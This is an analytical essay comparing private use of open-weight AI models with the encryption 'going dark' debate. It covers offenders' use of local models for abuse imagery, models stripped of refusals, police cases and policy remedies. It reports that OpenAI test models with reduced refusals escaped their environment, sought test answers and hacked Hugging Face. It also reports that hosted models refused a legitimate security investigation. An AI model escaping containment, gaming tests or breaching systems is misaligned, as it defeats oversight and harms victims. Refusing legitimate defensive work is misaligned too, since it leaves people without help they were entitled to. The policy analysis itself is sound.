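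The IWF's March 2026 report comes much closer to the original argument. Its analysts called open-source models the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate abuse imagery, because the models run locally, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. The analysts also saw offenders on dark-web forums warn one another against cloud-based models, citing surveillance, data retention and traceability. Some forums banned members who tried to use such services. The report describes the result as a loss of "visibility", not as going dark, but this is still the best evidence that the missing record matters, because it shows offenders choosing tools to avoid leaving evidence and explaining why. Comey could only predict that criminals would choose their tools this way.

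Europol, the EU's police agency, reported the same behaviour in a technical report sent to EU governments on 30 March. Europol (2026) found that most of the safety advice offenders gave one another was to run models only locally. One forum devoted to AI-generated abuse material banned requests for online generators. It had more than 165,000 registered accounts, though Europol cautioned that this is not a count of separate people. Europol also found that offenders were still using an image model from 2022. This supports the claim about recall, because four years of better safeguards in newer models had not affected the old copies.

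Europol's annual assessment of online crime, *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), is subtitled "How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime". Its nearest equivalent to "going dark" is "investigative blind spots", a phrase it applies to end-to-end encryption combined with legal and technical barriers, but not to AI. It says that offenders often make abuse imagery in offline models to get around content moderation, which concerns models' refusal to produce such material. Europol's recommendations on the two subjects also differ. On encryption, it wants lawful access to data and longer retention by service providers, while its main advice on AI is that the police should adopt it themselves.

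Europol also describes a problem that is almost the reverse of going dark. AI has multiplied the abuse imagery in circulation, so investigators have more material to sort through and more trouble identifying victims, and they can't always tell whether an image shows a real child in danger.

American lawmakers have mostly talked about whether models refuse requests. In late April 2026, a research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security demonstrated models without guardrails to members of the House of Representatives. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, quotes Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee. He found it frightening "how readily available some of this content or software is" and said people could use it to "build weapons of mass destruction". His quoted remarks do not mention "going dark" or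 evidence. The report itself notes that the developers of open-weight models cannot see what users ask.

Rebecca Portnoff, a specialist in AI and child safety, told Bloomberg that when people run a downloaded model on their own machines, others have "almost no way to have oversight" of it (Tangermann, 2026, *A Core Demographic of People Who Love AI*). She added that this gives offenders "a perceived sense of safety". That sense can be mistaken, since police have other ways of finding people and have caught some users of local models.

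### How much misuse there is

Models without refusals are now easy to find. Michigan Public reported that one public repository listed over 6,000 models that users had stripped of refusals with a single popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. Removing guardrails used to take time and expertise, and it no longer does. The count does not show how many people use these models, or for what. Some users want pornography, and security researchers and police forces have legitimate uses for models that will play a criminal. The models are also getting more capable. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment commissioned by the British government, put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

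The strongest evidence of actual harm concerns child abuse imagery. The IWF assessed 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, puts the total for all of 2025 at 4,512. Videos rose even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, a year in which open-source video models became much more widely available, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. According to the same page, the totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. That alone is unlikely to explain so large a rise, but the totals are not survey results. Also, an image often does not show which model produced it.

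Larger but less reliable numbers are also in circulation. Technology companies send reports of abuse material to an American clearinghouse, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and can tick a box marked "Generative AI". Tangermann gives the total as 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1.5 million in 2025, and presents these as reports of AI-generated material. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) published a correction for the first half of 2025. Of the nearly half a million reports with the box ticked in that period, about 380,000 came from Amazon, which had scanned the data it uses to train AI models and found known abuse material of real victims. Amazon said none of its reports concerned AI-generated images, so at least 78 percent of that half-year's total did not. People cited an inflated figure for months, as they had with the FBI's count of locked phones.

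The evidence on cybercrime is thinner. Europol calls the dark web an important hub for malicious language models, which criminals build themselves or adapt from legitimate products by removing the filters. Michigan Public describes a cybercrime forum where a user wanted help with scam calls and another member recommended software for removing a model's guardrails. It also reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on Trump Tower. These exchanges show that people want such models for crime, but not that a downloaded model made a particular crime possible. Pires also mentions chatbots for hackers that are sold by subscription, so some criminals don't download anything. Somebody has to run the server and take payments for these services, so there may be a customer list for the police to seize.

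Investigators worry about private use of AI because they can't see it, which also makes it hard to count. In the encryption dispute, the police could count their locked phones, but with a local model they may not know that anyone used AI at all. An abusive image enters the IWF's totals only if somebody shares it where analysts or the public can find it. The IWF believes that a substantial proportion of these images is out of its sight, on offline devices and in encrypted networks, which is plausible but impossible to check.

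Hosted models are misused too. Michigan Public notes that people have used popular chatbots, despite their guardrails, to plan mass violence and make fake sexual images of children. Europol found that fraudsters frequently rely on public models that they have tricked into complying, and it counted this as a weakness for the criminals. Offenders on the forums that ban online generators are unusually careful, and even the administrator in the OpenAI case, who ran sites on the dark web, used ChatGPT. Comparing known cases would not show whether misuse of hosted or local models is more common, because hosted models leave records that can bring a case to light, while misuse of a local model may go unnoticed.

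## Whether the comparison with encryption holds

Critics told the FBI that people with encrypted phones could still leave plenty of evidence elsewhere. The same may be true of someone who runs a model at home and so leaves no logs with an AI company. Two other replies from the encryption dispute have also returned: that the police are losing a kind of access they had only briefly, and that criminals will never choose the restricted version of a tool.

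### How police found makers and buyers of AI abuse imagery

Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, is charged with using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model, to make abuse imagery on his own laptop. The appeals court opinion in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) gives the government's account of how agents found him. In October 2023 Instagram's owner, Meta, reported an account that had sent a minor what looked like AI-generated images and explained in the same messages how he had made them. Investigators linked the account to Anderegg and searched his home, laptop and phones under a warrant. They recovered the text of his prompts as well as the images, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Arrested for Producing, Distributing, and Possessing AI-Generated Images of Minors*.

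The agents therefore got the prompts without help from any AI company, but only because Meta learned what the messages contained and the agents could read the laptop. End-to-end encryption would have made it harder for Meta to learn the contents. With a local model, the seized device may hold the only copy of the prompts, so device encryption is a bigger obstacle than with a hosted model.

Operation Cumberland, which Europol coordinated, began with a Danish man who ran a website where he distributed AI-generated child abuse imagery he had made. Customers made a small online payment for a password. The BBC's *Dozens arrested in global hit against AI-generated child abuse* reported that police had identified 272 suspects, arrested 25 people and seized 173 devices. According to the Council of Europe's *Operation “Cumberland”, on AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, investigators connected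 one of those arrested, a man living in Banja Luka, Bosnia and Herzegovina, to the site through his access to it and his PayPal payments. This evidence came from his use of a website and a payment company, so it would have been the same whether the seller ran his model locally or used a hosted one.

Across the two cases, investigators relied on a platform's report, the suspect's own messages, account records, payments and seized devices. All of this evidence except the devices existed because the suspects had dealt with other people. Someone who generates images alone and never shares them may leave evidence only on a computer that nobody has a reason to search. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack may leave no evidence outside the computer until they buy materials or act. Fraud is different because victims complain and investigators can follow bank transfers.

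For some private use, the government lacks legal authority as well as evidence. On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the charge that Anderegg possessed obscene images at home. The Supreme Court protected private possession of obscene material in 1969, and in 2002 it distinguished images made without real children from records of real abuse. Prosecutors argued that realistic AI images make it harder to prove that a photograph shows a real child. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had already rejected this argument, though they had "some misgivings" about following a precedent that old. The ruling is narrow, since the charges of producing the images and sending them to a minor still stand, but "going dark" is the wrong term for the cases it covers.

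### A record only a few years old

Jonathan Zittrain of the *Don't Panic* group wrote in 2016 that people spoke of "going dark" only because the state was losing something "it fleetingly had access to". Just Security's *Moving Beyond the "Going Dark" Frame* quotes the remark. It fits chat logs even better than phones, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022 and the first known federal warrant for its users' data came to light three years later. When a suspect switches to a local model, the police lose a kind of record they did not have in 2021.

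If enough people ask local models questions they would once have typed into a search engine, the police will have less evidence than they had in 2021, before chatbots were widely used. Someone who wanted to know how to make a poison then might have used a search engine, which kept a record, or asked a chemist, who might have refused, remembered the conversation or called the police. A local model can replace both. Nobody has measured how often people use one instead.

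Zittrain's point also concerns only records. It does not answer the worry that a model without guardrails will help someone commit a crime, because the harm to the victim is the same however long the police have been able to read chat logs.

### Whether restrictions would bind only defenders

*America Should Out-Open China*, published in 2026 by the cryptocurrency advocacy group Coin Center, revives Senator Leahy's objection to the Clipper chip and applies it to AI. It argues that criminals and hostile states "were never going to volunteer to use the penetrable version" of encryption when strong encryption was already spreading around the world. Restricting AI models, on this view, would weaken the people defending computer systems while attackers used whatever they liked. Coin Center concedes that open technologies will also empower criminals, but wants the law to punish misuse of a tool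 instead of controlling who has it.

Its main example is a break-in that July at Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most of the well-known open models. An AI agent stole credentials and moved through several of the company's internal systems over a weekend. The security team had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions and wanted to analyse it with AI. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published by Hugging Face, reports that the hosted models the team tried first blocked the requests, because the log was full of real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, a newsletter article, identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and did not send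 the stolen credentials outside the company.

Guardrails clearly got in the defenders' way here. But the attacker was a combination of OpenAI's own models, not a criminal with an open model, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. OpenAI had been testing the models with their refusals reduced, and they had escaped the test environment and searched for the answers to the test. Hugging Face itself wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

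OpenAI then admitted Hugging Face to a program that gives vetted defenders wider use of its models. This is another way to deal with the lockout, and it does not require anyone to publish weights. But it works only for defenders vetted in advance, and they must still send their attack data to an outside company. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia recommends that investigators keep a local model ready and says attackers are probably using such models already. The claim about attackers is plausible, but DeGrazia gives no example and teaches a paid course on the subject.

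The break-in also shows how a missing record can hinder an investigation. Hugging Face had a log of 17,000 actions but could not work out which model had attacked it. OpenAI could, because its security team had noticed the activity from its side. If a criminal had run an open-weight model on private servers, no model provider would have been there to notice.

Another weakness of the Clipper comparison is that people who rejected Clipper could get equally good encryption elsewhere, whereas people who avoid the best hosted models have to settle for something older. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma's *Untangling AI Openness* cites an October 2025 estimate that open models trail closed ones by about three months on average. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, puts the gap at about six months. Restrictions on the most capable models can therefore delay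 criminals' access to new abilities, which is more than Clipper could have done. The delay does little to prevent child abuse imagery, since offenders are still content with a model from 2022. It could help a good deal if defenders used those months to fix the flaws that the next open model will be able to find.

### A tool that can add to the harm

Leaving encryption alone meant the FBI lost some evidence. Doing the same with AI might also lead to more crimes, or worse ones, because a capable model could improve a plan for an attack as well as keep it private.

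Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it. Local models protect their users too, and this is where the two technologies are most alike. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, published in the Journal of Democracy, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes a dissident planning a protest who cannot risk using a hosted model because the authorities might obtain her questions. Gladstein admits that models small enough to run on a phone are not yet powerful enough for the AI assistants activists need. But a model can also be used against other people, so its effect on public safety depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

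That was the main disagreement in July 2026, when some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), which began with 35 signatories and grew to more than 150, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The letter conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that altered versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". It still opposed prohibition, arguing that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in a model they can inspect. It also argued that relying on a few closed models would give attackers a few single points of failure.

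Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which had not signed, replied on 27 July. Amodei rejected a ban and said Anthropic had never advocated one. Stopping American businesses from using open models would do nothing about misuse, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". Amodei proposed three measures instead:

1. The US should not sell China advanced chips or the equipment to make them, and should stop smuggling.
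2. It should act against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should have to pass through safety testing before release.

The first two are mainly about keeping China from overtaking the US, and only the third deals directly with misuse. Amodei also disputed the letter's claim about defenders. He argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly with easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well.

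The two sides take their best examples from different fields. The letter relied on the record of open-source software, where a defender who finds a flaw can often fix it within days, and the Hugging Face investigation supports that argument. Amodei's example was biology, where nobody can patch a population the way they patch software. Both could be right, in which case no single answer would cover all open models. Both sides also have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to hosted models, and many of the signatories sell the chips, servers and software that people use to run open ones.

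Amodei's position is also less permissive than simply rejecting a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", but did not say what should happen to one that fails a mandatory test. If the developer could not then publish it, the test would amount to a ban on that model. Nobel and colleagues similarly argue that a California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties after release that no developer of a published model could meet.

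Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, which signed the letter, doubts that the power to withdraw a model achieves much. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), he points out that a lab can cut off only its own customers, and that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models. This is a good argument against expecting anyone to recall models that are already public, but a weaker one against testing the next model, which nobody outside the lab has yet.

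Alexander would wait for a small disaster before restricting open models. He argues that governments react strongly once something has gone wrong, and that attacks that are twice as effective should come before attacks that are a thousand times as effective. He acknowledges the strongest objection, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that a small attack might not come first.

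### Marginal risk and the 2024 government review

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, had already looked at these questions in 2024. It framed them in terms of marginal risk, the risk that publishing weights adds to what people could do anyway. NTIA set three conditions for this risk: it must be greater with open weights than with closed models, greater than with other technology such as search engines, and come from future releases, beyond the risk from models already in circulation.

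The third condition separates two claims about local AI, that it deprives investigators of evidence and that it brings dangerous new capabilities. Anyone can already download a model that leaves no record with a company, so another release adds little to criminals' privacy, though it may greatly expand what they can do. The case for restricting future models therefore rests much more on their capabilities than on the evidence investigators would lose.

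In a fact sheet of 30 July 2024, NTIA (2024) recommended monitoring open models without restricting those then available. In its full recommendations, it explained that the evidence did not justify limits at the time, but also did not show that limits would never be appropriate. NTIA wanted the government to track the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. It also recognised that waiting for evidence could mean finding proof of a serious risk only after the weights were out, because researchers mostly study models that are already public.

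*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that President Trump rescinded the executive order behind the review in January 2025. It also cites a 2024 estimate that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task. If the later figure of three months is comparable, there is now very little time to prepare before open models catch up. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into a real company without anyone telling them to, which showed that closed models can do serious damage. NTIA planned to treat such abilities as an early warning of what open models would soon be able to do.

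### The "code is speech" rulings

An American law against publishing weights would face a constitutional objection that dates from the crypto wars. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the source code or his paper about it. Bernstein sued, and a Ninth Circuit appeals panel agreed that the First Amendment protected his source code, because cryptographers use code to explain ideas to one another. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing. The ruling has no legal force as a result, although other courts have adopted much of its reasoning.

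Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that this reasoning does not extend to weights. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret by reading them, and their main use is to make a computer do something. He allows for exceptions, such as when someone publishes weights as a protest against regulation, or when a restriction would in practice stop people from using AI models at all.

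The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a group of academics took the opposite view in a comment to NTIA, warning that courts might find that export controls on weights implicate the First Amendment and hinder scientific discussion. Rozenshtein has the stronger argument about what Bernstein's case decided, since it concerned code that people read. But researchers do study published weights, and he treats that use as secondary without showing that a court would have to do the same. Even if courts treated weights as speech, they might still uphold limits on distributing them. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for decoding DVDs was speech but upheld an order against distributing it.

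### Whether any remedy resembles exceptional access

The FBI wanted companies to be able to give investigators readable messages. The main proposals for open-weight AI have a different aim:

| Remedy | What it could do | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Identify models with dangerous abilities while the developer still controls them | Models from countries that do not take part |
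| Filtering training data | Keep some dangerous knowledge out of the weights | Knowledge that users add later |
| Limits on hosting sites | Make a model harder to find and download | Copies that people pass on directly |
| Chip controls | Slow the training of new frontier models | Models that already exist |

Testing does the most to address capabilities because it happens before the weights are released, which nobody can undo. Amodei acknowledged that testing would have to be global, and he hopes that China would cooperate on the risk of biological weapons out of self-interest. Filtering training data also happens before release, and it has an obvious use for image models. Nobel and colleagues cite an investigation that found thousands of abuse images in a widely used training dataset. But users can later add capabilities that the developer left out. According to the government, Anderegg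 added components to Stable Diffusion so that it could produce the explicit images he wanted.

Limits on hosting sites are easier to evade. NTIA noted that the French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central site that a government could order offline. Chip controls have no real counterpart in the encryption debate, because a student can write encryption software with few resources, while training a frontier model takes large numbers of scarce chips. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points.

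None of the four would let a detective read a user's prompts. The literal equivalent of exceptional access would be a local model that recorded prompts for the police. Weights are numbers, so the software that runs them would have to do the recording, and users choose that software. A more workable equivalent is to let the public use a model only on a company's servers, which NTIA listed as an option for models with strong evidence of risk. A company would then always be able to answer a warrant, as Sally Yates wanted for messages in 2015.

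Some of the old security objection would also apply to such a rule, because the company would hold a large store of private conversations that spies or dishonest employees could steal. The rule would also give governments power over who can use a model, as well as over evidence. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to two of its models. According to Khawam, the company could not check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

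Even without a new law, investigators may still have a company to ask for records about people who use the largest open models. Krikorian mentions one such model, Moonshot's Kimi, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to run a model of that size will have to rent servers, and the rental company will usually have an account name and a payment record, even if it never sees a prompt.
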